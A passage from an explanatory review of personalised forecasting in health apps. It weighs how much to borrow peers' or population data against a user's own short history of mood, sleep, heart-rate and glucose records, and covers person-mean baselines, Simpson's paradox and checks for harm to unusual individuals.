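| Simple neural network | not tested | 0.511 | 0.773 | 0.024 | 0.461 |
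| Transformer | 0.744 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.046 | 0.034 |

An accuracy of 0.59 is weak even with four categories, because 63% of all reports were normal and a forecast of "normal" every week would be right about that often without using any data. One of the one-peer models, a penalised linear regression, did almost exactly that. It recognised 99% of normal weeks and practically none of the others, and its accuracy was 0.596.

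The drawback of training on one peer's data is low recall. The one-peer version of the boosted trees flagged fewer than 1% of severe weeks, while the population version flagged 32%. Only 3.9% of reports were severe, so the most similar student may never have filed one. A model built from decision trees can hardly forecast a score higher than any in its training data.

The recall figures may not all have been calculated the same way. Weighting the population trees' four recalls by how common each category was gives 0.773, close to the reported accuracy of 0.777. The same calculation for the one-peer transformer gives 0.62, well below its reported 0.753. One explanation is that the researchers averaged some recalls over students and counted a zero for anyone who never had a severe week, which would make the one-peer figures too low. But even if only one student in ten ever had a severe week,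 correcting for this would raise the recall for severe weeks from 0.007 to only 0.07.

The transformer did about equally well when trained on data from one peer, 89 peers or the student alone. The scores of 0.744 for own data and 0.777 for population data therefore come from different models, and Gala and colleagues did not train boosted trees on the student's own data. The transformer they used, PatchTST, normally subtracts the recent average from each series and adds it back to the forecast. If theirs did too, the level of the forecast came from the student's own recent weeks, whoever supplied the training data. The other population models also received the student's last four survey scores, so their inputs included substantial information about the student.

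Some of the poor one-peer results probably reflect a fitting problem. Even after further training on the student's own records, the one-peer linear regression had an accuracy of only 0.596, while a simple table of how the student's past scores had followed one another reached 0.708. The same regression's forecasts of behaviour had an R² of −48 (R² is the share of variation that a model explains, and a model that always forecasts the average gets 0). The tree models used a different fitting method and did no better at forecasting symptoms, so using a single peer probably hurt the results too.

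Further training on a student's own records also lowered the population regression's accuracy, from 0.772 to 0.732. This is weak evidence against personalisation, because the researchers changed the fitting method at the same step.

These results come from borrowing a single peer's data, an extreme case, and don't show how well borrowing from ten or twenty peers would have worked. The matching also did not use mood, and it relied on 15 weeks of behaviour, which is more history than many new users have. The students in Gala and colleagues' study had years of records, although the paper describes the personal-only setting as data-scarce. The reported accuracy is an average over all that time.

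They had no person-mean baseline either. The own-data transformer's accuracy ranged from 0.395 to 1.000 across students, and it tended to be lower for students whose scores varied more (correlation −0.89). Any model that forecasts no change will be perfectly accurate for someone who reports "normal" every week.

### Two weeks of ratings from 242 patients

Hammelrath and colleagues did include that baseline. They set aside 24 of their 242 outpatients as new users. For the other 218, they trained on the first 80% of each person's ratings, about 11 days, and tested on the rest. The models predicted each rating of negative emotion from watch, location, time and weather data for the two hours before it.

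Two of the models learn from everyone's data but keep a part specific to each person. A mixed-effects random forest starts with an ordinary random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, and adds a constant for each person. The fitting procedure repeatedly subtracts the current constants from the ratings, fits the forest to what remains, and re-estimates the constants from the forest's errors. If a patient's ratings average 0.8 points above the forest's forecasts, the model adds slightly less than 0.8 to that patient's next forecast, because partial pooling shrinks the constants toward zero.

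A person embedding is a list of adjustable numbers for each participant, 32 or 64 in this study. The neural network takes the list as input with the sensor data, and training adjusts both the lists and the network's weights. Participants with similar patterns can end up with similar lists, so nobody has to choose a similarity measure beforehand. Unlike a personal constant, an embedding can also change how the network responds to the sensor data, so exercise could raise the forecast for one participant and lower it for another.

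The table gives the mean absolute error in points on the seven-point scale.

| Forecast | Known patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 0.943 | 0.874 |
| Random forest | 0.932 | 0.867 |
| Random forest with background facts | 0.846 | 0.931 |
| Person mean | 0.600 | 0.682 |
| Mixed-effects random forest | 0.596 | 0.857 |
| Network with person embeddings | 0.609 | 0.693 |

Forecasting each patient's own average reduced the error from 0.943 to 0.600. The best model for known patients reduced it to 0.596, so the average alone accounts for 99% of that model's improvement. The sensors, the trees and the other patients' data together supplied the remaining 0.004 points.

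About half of the variation in the ratings came from differences between patients' usual levels, which a population model misses. Comparing a personalised model with a population model therefore mostly measures the value of knowing each patient's average, which an app can calculate without machine learning or other people's data.

The results for new patients need some care to interpret because the person mean and the embeddings used the first 80% of each new patient's data, while the other forecasts used none of it. The mixed-effects forest had no constants for these patients, so it did about as badly as an ordinary forest. No new patient in this test had only a day or two of ratings.

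Background facts such as age, medication and type of phone improved predictions for known patients but worsened them for new ones. With 218 people, a few such facts come close to identifying a person. The forest could probably use them to link patients in the training data to their levels, and then gave new patients the level of whoever they matched.

The study's root mean squared errors allow a rough estimate of how quickly a personal average becomes useful. The error was 1.15 for the overall mean and 0.80 for the person mean, which implies a variance of about 0.68 between patients' averages and 0.64 within patients. Using a patient's first rating as the forecast would give an error of about 1.13, hardly better than the overall mean, while partial pooling would give 0.98. After ten independent ratings, the personal average and partial pooling would both give 0.84. Because a patient's ratings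 are correlated, collecting the equivalent of ten independent ones might take a few days at eight ratings a day. Borrowing other people's data to estimate a patient's average would therefore be worthwhile only at the very start.

This study did not test a sensor model trained on one patient's data or on data from selected peers. It gives good evidence that sensors added little to the average, but no direct evidence about the choice of peers.

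### Mood and behaviour over longer periods

More data per person might reveal patterns that two weeks of data cannot. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues, 2026) followed 24 students aged 18 to 21 for up to a year. The students rated five feelings from 0 to 100 once a day, and their phones supplied 21 measures of behaviour. After quality checks, 2,786 days of data remained, an average of 116 per student.

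A model trained on everyone's data plus each student's identity number had an R² of 0.184 for sadness and 0.493 for happiness. A model given only the identity number scored 0.171 and 0.499. Practically all of the first model's predictive performance therefore came from each person's identity, as in the outpatient study.

Phanord and colleagues found the lowest errors with separate models for each student, but that result is misleading. When they pooled all the students' forecasts, these models had an R² of up to 0.536. Versions with every behaviour measure set to zero still reached up to 0.501, because a model can raise its pooled R² by predicting higher happiness for students who are usually happier. When the researchers scored the test sets separately, R² was negative for all five feelings, meaning the models did worse than a constant forecast.

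Their population model shows how test design can make a model look successful. It explained up to 38% of the variation without any identity numbers when test days were chosen at random, but R² was between −0.11 and 0.01 when entire students were held out. Habits such as how far someone travels from home can reveal whose day it is, which helps only if the training data include that person's usual mood. Predicting randomly chosen days is also easier than forecasting, so the weak results for behaviour, if anything, overstate how well it would predict future days.

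Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2022) reached a much more favourable conclusion in an earlier study, *Personalized Mood Prediction from Patterns of Behavior Collected with Smartphones*. They studied 183 students with symptoms of depression for a median of 171 days. They compared separate models for each person, one shared model, and a shared model with a personal constant, testing each on the last 30% of each person's scores. They report that their personalised approach reduced the error by 65.7% compared with predicting from past severity alone.

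That baseline is more demanding than a population mean, so knowing the person's level can't fully explain the result. But the participants had a median of only 13 depression scores each. Balliu and colleagues filled in the days between scores with a smooth curve, which is easier to forecast than a person's actual ratings. They also had 1,325 candidate inputs, a very large number for models trained on about nine measured scores. Still, they found that visiting a wider mix of places was associated with worse depression in some people and milder depression in others, a difference that a shared model with personal constants cannot represent.

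Nicolaou and colleagues compared how well population networks and versions fine-tuned to each person forecast behaviour. Fine-tuning one network reduced its error in forecasting sleep eight days ahead from 34 to 22 minutes for people with about 84 days of data. Repeating the last recorded value gave an error of 35 minutes, only one minute worse than the population network. The researchers explain that population models drift towards an average night that is too long or too short for the individual.

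This again suggests that much of the gain came from learning the person's level, but the study has no person-mean baseline to confirm it. The researchers also don't describe keeping part of each person's data for testing after fine-tuning. If they tested the models on the same data they used for fine-tuning, the reported errors are too low. Their reported range of 16% to 60% improvement also doesn't match their tables, in which one network's error in forecasting steps rose from 880 to 943.

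In a second dataset, people had only about 22 hourly observations each. Fine-tuning improved forecasts one hour ahead but made longer ones up to 40% worse. Personalisation failed on the longer forecasts for lack of data, although results from 22 hours of movement data are a poor guide to how well it would work with 22 days of mood ratings.

### Error by days of own data

The clearest measurements of how much of a person's own data a model needs come from glucose forecasting. People with type 1 diabetes, who make little or no insulin, often wear a sensor that measures glucose every five minutes. In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) fitted personal models for 25 such people using between 1 and 15 days of data, and a longer version using a median of about 22 days. They tested every version on the same later period. The table shows the median person's mean absolute error in milligrams per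 decilitre (mg/dL).

| Days of own data | 30 minutes ahead | 60 minutes ahead | 120 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 42.4 |
| 3 | 20.6 | 29.7 | 36.6 |
| 6 | 19.1 | 28.0 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 19.1 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| 15 | 18.3 | 25.8 | 33.1 |
| About 22 | 16.2 | 25.0 | 30.2 |

For the 30-minute forecast, 60% of the total improvement came in the first three days. Errors also varied less between people over time, with the middle half of participants ranging from 18.8 to 38.0 after one day and from 15.7 to 20.7 after 15 days. The first day was a good guide to the following weeks for only some people.

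Two features of the design probably exaggerate the disadvantage of a short history. Zhang and colleagues always used the earliest days, so the one-day models relied on data about three weeks older than the test period. They could also stop training the longest version when its forecasts for a separate validation period were best, but they trained the shorter ones for a fixed time.

The models are personal-only in that each was fitted without anyone else's records. But training also pulled each network towards a simple equation for how insulin and food affect glucose, with fixed values for how fast their effects wear off. Those values came from earlier research on other people, so even the one-day model relied indirectly on other people's data.

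The table can't show when borrowing stops being useful, because there was no population or peer-based model to compare with. Comparing such a model's error with the errors in the table would show this. For example, if a population model had an error of 20 mg/dL at 30 minutes, it would be the better choice for only about the first four days.

*Personalized Blood Glucose Forecasting from Limited CGM Data Using Incrementally Retrained LSTM* (Shen and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that starting from a borrowed model was more accurate than starting from scratch. Shen and Kleinberg had 20 models, each trained on one person with more than 1,000 days of data. For each of 126 people, they tried all 20 on the first day's readings, kept the one with the smallest error, and retrained it daily on the person's own data up to day 50. They repeated the test with 226 people and 32 models from another dataset.

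A single peer can help under the right conditions. Shen and Kleinberg chose the peer whose model best forecast the outcome itself, using up to 288 readings, whereas Gala and colleagues matched people on behaviour and hoped that their moods would also be similar. However, the 20 models came from the same dataset as the 126 people. If the researchers did not prevent those 20 people from being matched with their own models, the results for them would be greatly overstated.

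In glucose research, neither personal nor population models consistently perform better. *A Review on Machine Learning Approaches for the Prediction of Glucose Levels* (2026) found that population models usually had better reported results, but that the results depended on how studies split their data and on the amount and quality of the data. In one study it covers, population models fine-tuned to each patient performed best for most participants.

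The benefit of training a model on a person's own data doesn't depend only on how much data there is. In *Deep Learning-Based Hypoglycemia Classification Across Multiple Prediction Horizons* (2025), this training improved warnings of low glucose in the near future, and the person who gained most had only 227 low readings. The researchers suggest that those readings happened to be representative. *Double-Layer Simplified Complex Interval Neural Network Stacking for Blood Glucose Prediction* reports that, with about nine and a half days of data per person, personal models had lower errors than a general one, though it tested them on very few patients.

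*Multi-Patient Vision Transformer for Markerless Tumor Motion Forecasting* compared a population model with personal models trained from scratch on different amounts of the patient's own data. The models forecast how a tumour moves as the patient breathes. The personal models did not significantly beat the population model with small or moderate amounts of data, and had only a slight advantage with a lot. This advantage appeared in tracking and very short forecasts but disappeared further ahead, where breathing becomes hard for any model to predict.

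Blood pressure research has come close to making the person mean part of the method. Watches and finger sensors estimate blood pressure indirectly, from the pulse. *Personalized Calibration and Hybrid Feature Fusion for Continuous Blood Pressure Estimation* calculates

(1 − α) × model's estimate + α × person's baseline

where the baseline is the average from the person's earliest recording. This has the same form as the mixture of own and peers' means described earlier, with a population model in place of the peers. *Optimizing Input Feature Sets Using Catch-22 and Personalization* concludes that adding a person's measured average and spread gives reliable estimates over long periods, while a version without them does not. As with mood, the personal information that matters most is simple, but here somebody has to measure it with a proper device first.

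### Why the results differ

| Study | Own data per person | Rivals | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gala and colleagues | Years of weekly ratings | Personal-only, one peer, population | Later weeks, new students |
| Hammelrath and colleagues | About 11 days | Population, person mean, two hybrids | Later ratings, new patients |
| Phanord and colleagues | 116 days on average | Personal-only, population, person mean | Random days, new students |
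| Balliu and colleagues | Median of 171 days | Personal-only, population, past severity | Last 30% |
| Nicolaou and colleagues | About 84 days, or 22 hours | Population, fine-tuned, last value | Unclear for fine-tuned models |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 to 22 days | Personal-only | Last 20% |
| Shen and Kleinberg | 1 to 50 days | Personal-only, one peer | Next day |
| Yang and colleagues | Half of each history | Personal-only, similar peers, population | Second half |

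The choice of baseline is the biggest reason that comparisons disagree. Personalised mood models predict far better than a population model that uses no information about the person, but only slightly better than the person's own average. Improvements over a population model, including those that Yang and colleagues report for loneliness, are therefore hard to interpret without a comparison to that average.

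The number of peers also matters, but few studies vary it. One student's records contained too few bad weeks to train a model on severe symptoms, but there were enough in the records of 89 students. The best number may still be much smaller than the full group, since Yang and colleagues often got better results using only a fraction of their participants.

Days are a poor unit for comparing how much data a person has on different outcomes. A glucose sensor produces about 2,000 readings in a week, while a weekly survey would take 38 years to produce as many. The glucose readings are highly correlated, so the difference in useful information is smaller, but a week of them still covers some 20 meals, while a week of mood data may cover one bad day. Glucose also responds to food and insulin in the same direction in everyone, which makes another person's model a sensible place to start, whereas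 the link between behaviour and mood can run in opposite directions in different people.

Only some of these studies provide evidence about people with just days of data. Zhang and colleagues tested short histories directly, and Shen and Kleinberg followed people from their second day. Hammelrath and colleagues had short histories but tested only one length. *Predicting postprandial glucose excursions to personalize dietary interventions for type-2 diabetes management* trained personal models on about six days of data to predict rises in glucose after meals. F1 scores averaged about 75% but ranged from 20% to 100% across individuals, so the approach can fail for some people even when the average is good.

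Other claims about short histories go beyond the evidence. Nicolaou and colleagues say that fine-tuning needs at least one to two weeks of data, but they tested it with about 84 days and with 22 hours, and nothing in between. They also recommend a general forecasting model, trained on unrelated time series, for people with little or no data, but in their main test that model received 64 days of each person's history as input.

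*Physics-informed graph neural networks for robust cross-patient epileptic seizure prediction* reports 79.8% accuracy for patients outside the training data and that two or three seizures are enough for calibration. Recording that many could take most of a year for someone who has a seizure every few months.

*Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* reports that its method is robust when the user's history is limited. That history is part of a laboratory session. The 15 participants each supplied an average of 736 one-minute windows starting three seconds apart, or about 37 minutes of signal. Neighbouring windows share 57 of their 60 seconds, so the most similar earlier record could be almost a copy of the new one. An app with three days of someone's data would rarely find such a close match.

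## When peers misrepresent the person

Borrowed records can lower the average forecast error and still give the model the wrong pattern for the target person. The woman with the smartwatch wants to know how her sleep changes when she walks more than usual. Her peers' records show how sleep differs between people who walk a lot and people who don't, and how the peers' own sleep responds to walking, but her sleep may not follow either pattern.

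### When a group pattern holds within one person

A process is ergodic if measuring many people once gives the same statistics as measuring one person many times. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) name two conditions for this. Homogeneity means that everyone follows the same statistical model, and stationarity means that the model's statistical properties stay constant over time.

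*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates ergodicity with a spreadsheet that has 100 people as rows and 100 occasions as columns. In an ergodic process, the average of a column equals the average of a row. If smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population smoked, each person would smoke for 20% of their life.

A link between two variables across a group can even run in the opposite direction within one person. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) gives the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have more practice, but each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

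Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six samples from the United States and the Netherlands. Five contained mood or symptom diaries lasting six to 100 days, and the sixth contained heart recordings. For each pair of variables, they calculated the correlation across people on each of many occasions, then compared these results with the correlation over time within each person.

For 14 of the 15 variables, the average level was statistically the same whether it was calculated across people or within them. The average correlations agreed in only four of nine comparisons, and individuals' correlations were spread two to four times as widely as the group's. In one sample of 78 people, just over half of whom had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, the average correlation between worry and low mood was 0.71 across people but 0.40 within them, with individual values ranging from −0.11 to 0.89.

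Even when correlations across people and within them are similar on average, they can be a poor guide to individuals. Among 83 people with personality disorders, the correlation between positive and negative emotions averaged 0.01 across people and 0.05 within them, but the standard deviation between individuals was 0.23. Some people had fewer negative emotions on days with more positive ones, while others had more of both.

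The "two to four times" figure is hard to interpret on its own. The spread of the group correlations shows how much the result changes when the same people answer on another occasion, not how much individuals differ. The spread between individuals is more informative, and most of it seems to reflect real differences. The correlations between worry and low mood had a standard deviation of 0.22 across individuals. With about 130 ratings per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07, or somewhat more if the ratings are serially correlated.

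In their 2019 reply *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried dispute the claim that group findings apply to individuals only if a process is ergodic. They argue that group and individual patterns can also match once the analyst accounts for differences between people and changes over time, which they call conditional equivalence. Choosing similar peers is an attempt to achieve this, but people who match on recorded features may still respond differently.

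In *Group-to-Individual Generalizability and Individual-Level Inferences in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Mattoni, Fisher and colleagues (2025) later reviewed how the two conditions apply to brain research and concluded that most processes in the field probably fail them. They recommend collecting much more data from each person and studying individuals alongside groups.

Mistry and colleagues then found reversals in brain scans of 4,423 children, who pressed a button after a "go" signal but had to hold back if a stop signal followed. According to Stanford Medicine (2026), children who were slower on average had more activity in a network involved in daydreaming, but when an individual child was slower than usual, activity in that network fell.

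The two analyses measured brain activity somewhat differently. The comparison between children used the difference in activity between successful stopping and ordinary responses, while the comparison within children used changes in the signal from trial to trial. Using different measures could have caused some of the reversal, so the study is weaker evidence than it would be if both analyses had used the same measure.

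### How pooling can reverse the advice

In a made-up example, an app matches the woman with three peers of similar age and resting heart rate. Each person contributes equal numbers of quiet and active days, and the table shows their average steps and sleep the following night.

| Person | Steps on quiet days | Sleep after quiet days | Steps on active days | Sleep after active days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
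| The woman | 4,000 | 6.4 hours | 6,000 | 6.0 hours |
| Peer 1 | 7,000 | 7.0 hours | 9,000 | 6.6 hours |
| Peer 2 | 10,000 | 7.6 hours | 12,000 | 7.2 hours |
| Peer 3 | 13,000 | 8.2 hours | 15,000 | 7.8 hours |

All four people sleep 24 minutes less after an active day. But the people who walk more also sleep more, so a regression line through all eight points rises by 10 minutes for every 1,000 steps. An app using that line would tell the woman that 2,000 extra steps will give her 20 more minutes of sleep. The line explains 70% of the variation in the table, even though it slopes the wrong way for all four people.

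Tripling the weight of the woman's records, so that they make up half the total, doesn't help. The line still predicts a gain of about 20 minutes, because the differences between people are still much larger than those between one person's days.

Subtracting each person's own averages before fitting the line, as described earlier, solves the problem here and gives the correct loss of 24 minutes. It would not be enough if the peers really did sleep 24 minutes longer after their active days. The woman's records would then need more than half the total weight for the model to estimate a loss rather than a gain.

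Such differences are plausible. *The physiological relationship between sleep and exercise* describes models in which evening exercise compromises sleep on only 15% of nights in women and 21% in men. Advice based on the usual night could be wrong for someone whose sleep is often affected by evening exercise.

*Personalized physical activity recommendations for people with axial spondyloarthritis* reports a study of 18 people with a form of inflammatory arthritis. Across 1,306 days of pooled data, activity did not correlate significantly with the duration of light or deep sleep (the largest correlation was 0.07). When the researchers analysed each person separately, five had significant correlations, each with a different pattern. They examined several activity measures over several time windows, so some of those five results could be due to chance.

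Larger studies can separate differences between people from changes within them. *Longitudinal Associations of Sedentary Behavior and Physical Activity With Sleep Duration* followed people who had been treated for colorectal cancer. Those with higher total activity had more variable sleep duration, but this link came only from differences between people, so it gives no reason to expect that any one person would sleep more regularly by being less active.

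Li and Song (2026), in *Nightly Sleep and Next‐Day Physical Activity Structure and Volume*, analysed 81,537 adults in the UK Biobank health study. After people slept longer than their own average, they moved more intensely overall the next day but spent less time in moderate to vigorous activity. The large sample makes the estimate of this average within-person pattern very precise, but about six nights per person are too few to establish the pattern for any particular participant.

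Medical research has the same difficulty. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study of 30 individuals in which the link between mood and cortisol varied greatly from person to person. The paper adds that dividing people into subgroups may not help, because researchers often don't know which characteristics to group them by.

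### The cost to unusual people

Borrowing can also harm someone when the app needs only an average. In the earlier heart-rate example, the woman's four-day mean has an expected squared error of 9, and people's usual heart rates have a standard deviation of 3 bpm, so the best weight on a precisely known group mean is 0.5.

For a person whose usual heart rate is *d* bpm from the group mean, the expected squared error is then

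0.5² × 9 + 0.5² × *d*² = 2.25 + 0.25*d*²

This exceeds 9 when *d* is more than about 5.2 bpm. If the differences between people follow a normal distribution, about 8% of people are that far from the mean. The average error across everyone falls from 9 to 4.5, while the average error in this 8% rises from 9 to 12.8.

| Own days | Weight on the group | Average error | Share of people made worse | Error for someone 9 bpm from the group |
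|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 9.0 | 0% | 9.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 5.6 | 0.8% | 10.1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 8% | 22.5 |
| 36 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 15% | 1.6 |

Halving the weight loses a quarter of the average improvement, but about 90% fewer people are harmed. Developers of an app that has to work acceptably for nearly everyone may therefore choose a lower weight than the one that minimises average error.

The share of people harmed isn't enough by itself, as the last row shows. After 36 days, the weight that minimises average error makes more people worse off than it did after four days, but hardly any of them would notice. Someone 9 bpm from the group has an error of 1.6, compared with 1.0 using only their own data.

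After only four days, borrowing from peers can still hide a sign of illness. Suppose a runner's usual heart rate is 51 bpm and the group average is 60. With a weight of 0.5 on the group average, the app's estimate of the runner's usual rate will be 55.5 bpm on average. If an infection then raises the runner's heart rate to 57, the app will register an increase of only 1.5 bpm instead of 6.

These figures depend on the normal distribution. If a few people differ greatly from everyone else, the harm to them can be much larger, even when the average error is the same.

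### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A model can forecast well without showing what would happen if the person behaved differently. Suppose the woman works late shifts in a shop, which keep her on her feet for hours and make her sleep badly. Her step count would help predict a bad night, but walking less on her days off would not improve her sleep.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this distinction in randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, in *Calibrated Transfer Learning for Survival Prediction and Treatment Inference*. Their method learns a risk score from patients in an earlier study and keeps it fixed when analysing the new patients. It then adds a correction for a few characteristics whose effects may have changed and re-estimates the underlying death rate.

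They tested it by transferring information between two lung cancer trials, POPLAR and OAK. With 100 training patients, the method lowered the integrated Brier score by 4.3% compared with a standard survival model fitted without the borrowed score. The integrated Brier score averages the squared error of survival predictions over the follow-up period. The estimate of the treatment's effect did not become more precise.

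Borrowing can also bias that estimate, even though random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start. In a constructed example, each group begins with 100 frail and 100 robust patients. Without treatment, 60 frail and 20 robust patients die in the first year, and treatment halves both numbers. That leaves 40 frail and 80 robust patients in the untreated group, and 70 frail and 90 robust in the treated group. Frail patients make up 33% of the untreated survivors and 44% of the treated survivors.

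If the borrowed risk score underestimates the danger of frailty, the treated survivors will die at a higher rate than the score predicts, and the analysis will attribute part of the excess to the treatment. The bias depends on which patients the score gets wrong, so two scores that predict equally well can give very different treatment estimates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a further adjustment that removes most of this bias under certain conditions. In their simulations, it restored the accuracy of the confidence intervals.

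Apps that give "what if" advice usually have a harder task, because nobody assigned their users' behaviour at random. Subramanian and Rahmani's augmented models forecast the effect of a low-sleep night from links in the student's and peers' records, and hidden causes could have produced the links in either set. Accurate forecasts on later days would not show that the links are causal. If the woman's own records support it, an app can reasonably report that she has tended to sleep less after active days, but that pattern does not establish that walking less will lengthen her sleep.

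The woman could get better evidence from an experiment in which she tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to have an active or a quiet day. But if her sleep varies from night to night with a standard deviation of one hour, she would need about 200 independent nights for an 80% chance of detecting a 24-minute effect.

Borrowing results from other people's experiments would shorten the wait. Adolf and Fried note that random assignment lets researchers interpret a treatment effect as applying to the average person, provided the effect is stable over time. But the woman may not respond like the average person.

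Giving everyone the same advice may then be the better choice. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, point out that personalised treatment can never do worse than the best single treatment in theory, but sometimes does in practice. Finding the best treatment for each subgroup generally takes much more data than finding the best one for everyone. They developed a test that uses existing data to assess whether a personalised policy is likely to do better than the best single treatment. A developer could run it before letting an app personalise its advice.

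### When the person changes

A person's peers can stop being a good match. Illness, a new medication or pregnancy can change the person's usual heart rate, sleep or response to exercise, while the app keeps using peers it chose from earlier records. The diaries that Fisher and colleagues analysed lasted at most 100 days, so they are a poor guide to such changes.

Suppose the woman's usual heart rate is 60 bpm for 32 days. She then starts a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and her usual rate falls to 52. After four days on the drug, her 36-day average is 59.1. An app that treats all 36 days alike will calculate that this average is accurate to within about 1 bpm, but it is about 7 bpm above her new usual rate.

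If her peers average 60, their data will match her outdated average, so methods that reduce borrowing when the two sets of data conflict won't reduce it. The app should instead treat her records from before the change like those of a peer who differs from her by 8 bpm. By the earlier formula, those records should get a weight of about 0.12, and the four new days should get the other 0.88.

The app may not know that she has started a new drug. With four days of readings, a drop of 8 bpm is 2.7 times the standard error, so the app would probably notice it. A drop of 3 bpm would take about 16 days to reach two standard errors. Asking users about new medication, illness or pregnancy would be faster, though it means collecting more sensitive data.

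After such a change, it can help to borrow how much other people's readings changed, rather than the readings themselves. For example, resting heart rate usually rises during pregnancy. An app could take a woman's average from before pregnancy and add the typical rise among other women by the same week. This avoids pulling her estimate towards those of women whose heart rates were always higher, but it assumes that hers rises by a similar amount.

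Wang, Cardie and Galhotra (2026), in *Target-Constrained Pooling for Trajectory Extrapolation*, combine both kinds of borrowing to forecast how a partly observed curve will continue. One estimate of the endpoint is the average final level of other, completed curves. The other is made by finding the point on each completed curve that best matches the target's recent values, then borrowing the change that followed. Combining the two lowered average error by 2.7% to 4.5% compared with using levels alone, and by 1.7% to 2.4% compared with using changes alone.

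### Checking whether borrowing does harm

The most direct check is to compare each person's forecast errors on later records with and without borrowing. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) makes a similar comparison for groups. It measures how much a group's error falls when a personalised model replaces a generic one, and counts a rise in error as harm. Developers can calculate how borrowing changes each person's error, then report how many people did worse and by how much.

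Wang, Cardie and Galhotra found that borrowing data can reduce the average error while making many individual forecasts worse. They made forecasts for 25,245 curves, none of which came from patients. Some showed how cancer cells responded to different doses of a drug, and others showed how machine-learning models improved with more training. Borrowing from other curves reduced the average error by 36% to 42%, depending on the original forecasting method, and reduced it in all 100 combinations of method, dataset and forecasting direction. But between 4,900 and 7,321 forecasts (19% to 29%) became worse.

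They also added up all the increases in error, which they call total degradation. The method that worsened 4,900 forecasts increased their error by about 0.11 on average, while the one that worsened 7,321 increased it by about 0.08. Their total degradation was therefore similar, at 547 and 585. The average error before borrowing was about 0.4 for both methods.

To limit the harm, they adjusted how strongly the borrowed information could change each forecast, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full correction). They chose the strengths that gave the lowest average error on a separate set of curves. Compared with using full strength, this cut total degradation by 34% to 40% and changed the average error by no more than 2%, usually for the better.

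To combine the two borrowed estimates, they then picked the mixture with the least degradation among those whose average error was no higher than that of an equal mixture. Compared with minimising average error alone, this reduced degradation by a further 9% to 11% and raised the average error by less than 0.7%.

These results support the heart-rate calculation, in which a lower weight prevented much of the harm with a modest downside. But the method sets one pair of strengths for a whole set of similar curves, so it can't protect an unusual one. Drug responses in cells and learning curves also tend to have smoother shapes than a person's mood or sleep, so the balance between benefit and harm could be quite different in health apps.

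Another check is to replace the target person's history with a stranger's. If the forecast for her is just as accurate, her own history isn't improving it. In *Patient, Place, Prior (P3)*, Gu, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied this test to a model that uses two earlier breast MRI scans to predict a numerical summary of a later one, taken after months of drug treatment and before surgery.

In 87 patients, the model's error was 0.0015 lower (95% interval 0.0001 to 0.0029) when it used the patient's own history than when it used another patient's, compared with a total error of about 0.52. Gu and colleagues also compared the patient's own history with a population average, which they calculated by running the model on the histories of all 409 training patients and averaging the results. Using the patient's own history reduced the error by 0.0008, but the interval ran from −0.0007 to 0.0022, so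 the advantage is uncertain.

Comparing a person's own data with a group average is a much stricter test than comparing them with a stranger's data. In the heart-rate example, a stranger's usual heart rate, even if known perfectly, has an expected squared error of 18 as an estimate of the woman's, because both people differ from the group mean. The group mean has an expected squared error of 9, the same as the mean of her own four days.

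Gu and colleagues swapped the histories in only one part of the model, a neural network that corrects a simpler forecast. The simpler forecast always used the patient's own scans, so the results don't show whether the whole forecast is better than a population average. The researchers had also used the same patients while developing the model, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. They add that the test concerns prediction and can't identify treatment effects.

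Developers of augmented models could adapt the test by replacing the target person's records with a stranger's, to see whether her own data still matter once the training set includes her peers' records. They could also replace the chosen peers with random people to see whether similarity matters. Wang, Cardie and Galhotra made a comparison similar to the second test. Borrowing from curves in other groups reduced the error by 14.5% to 24.4%, and borrowing from the curve's own group removed another 14.7% to 17.5% of the original error. Less similar curves could therefore provide roughly half the benefit.

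If these checks reveal harm, the app can lower the weight on the peers, choose different peers or stop borrowing for that person. It should test the new setting on still later records. Otherwise it may pick a weight that just happened to suit the test days.

### What a short history can show

The people who most need borrowed data have the fewest records for testing it. Suppose a user's own average heart rate is exactly right at 51 bpm, but borrowing raises the estimate to 55.5. Daily readings have a standard deviation of 6 bpm. Over 14 later days, the borrowed estimate would have the lower error about 8% of the time by chance. A standard test would give a clear result against borrowing only about 30% of the time.

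The user would need about 56 independent days of data for an 80% chance of a clear result. By then, they would have enough of their own data that the best weight on the group would be about 0.06, so the original question would hardly matter. Serial correlation would make the wait longer.

Chance also distorts the reported share of people harmed. If borrowing helped every user by half a standard error, about 31% would still appear worse off. The counts for the cell and learning curves may include such errors, since some curves had only three later points for testing. Developers should therefore report the uncertainty in each person's result along with the count.

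Combining people into groups gives a more reliable test of whether personalisation benefits them, but only if the groups are large enough. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) derives a minimum error rate for any test of whether every group benefits. The minimum depends on the number of people in each group, and at worst the test is no better than a coin toss. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 1,024 groups, so a study with 4,000 participants would average about four people per group.

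For a new user, the app therefore has little to rely on except evidence from other people. Developers can measure how often different weights on peer data harmed earlier users and start with one that rarely did, such as 0.25 in the heart-rate example. The app can then reduce that weight as the user's own records accumulate, without waiting for proof that the peers are wrong.

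## Who has no good peers

A weight that rarely harmed earlier users is a safe starting point for a new user only if some of those earlier users resembled the new one. When one kind of person dominates the pool of possible peers, the weight may not be safe for everyone else.

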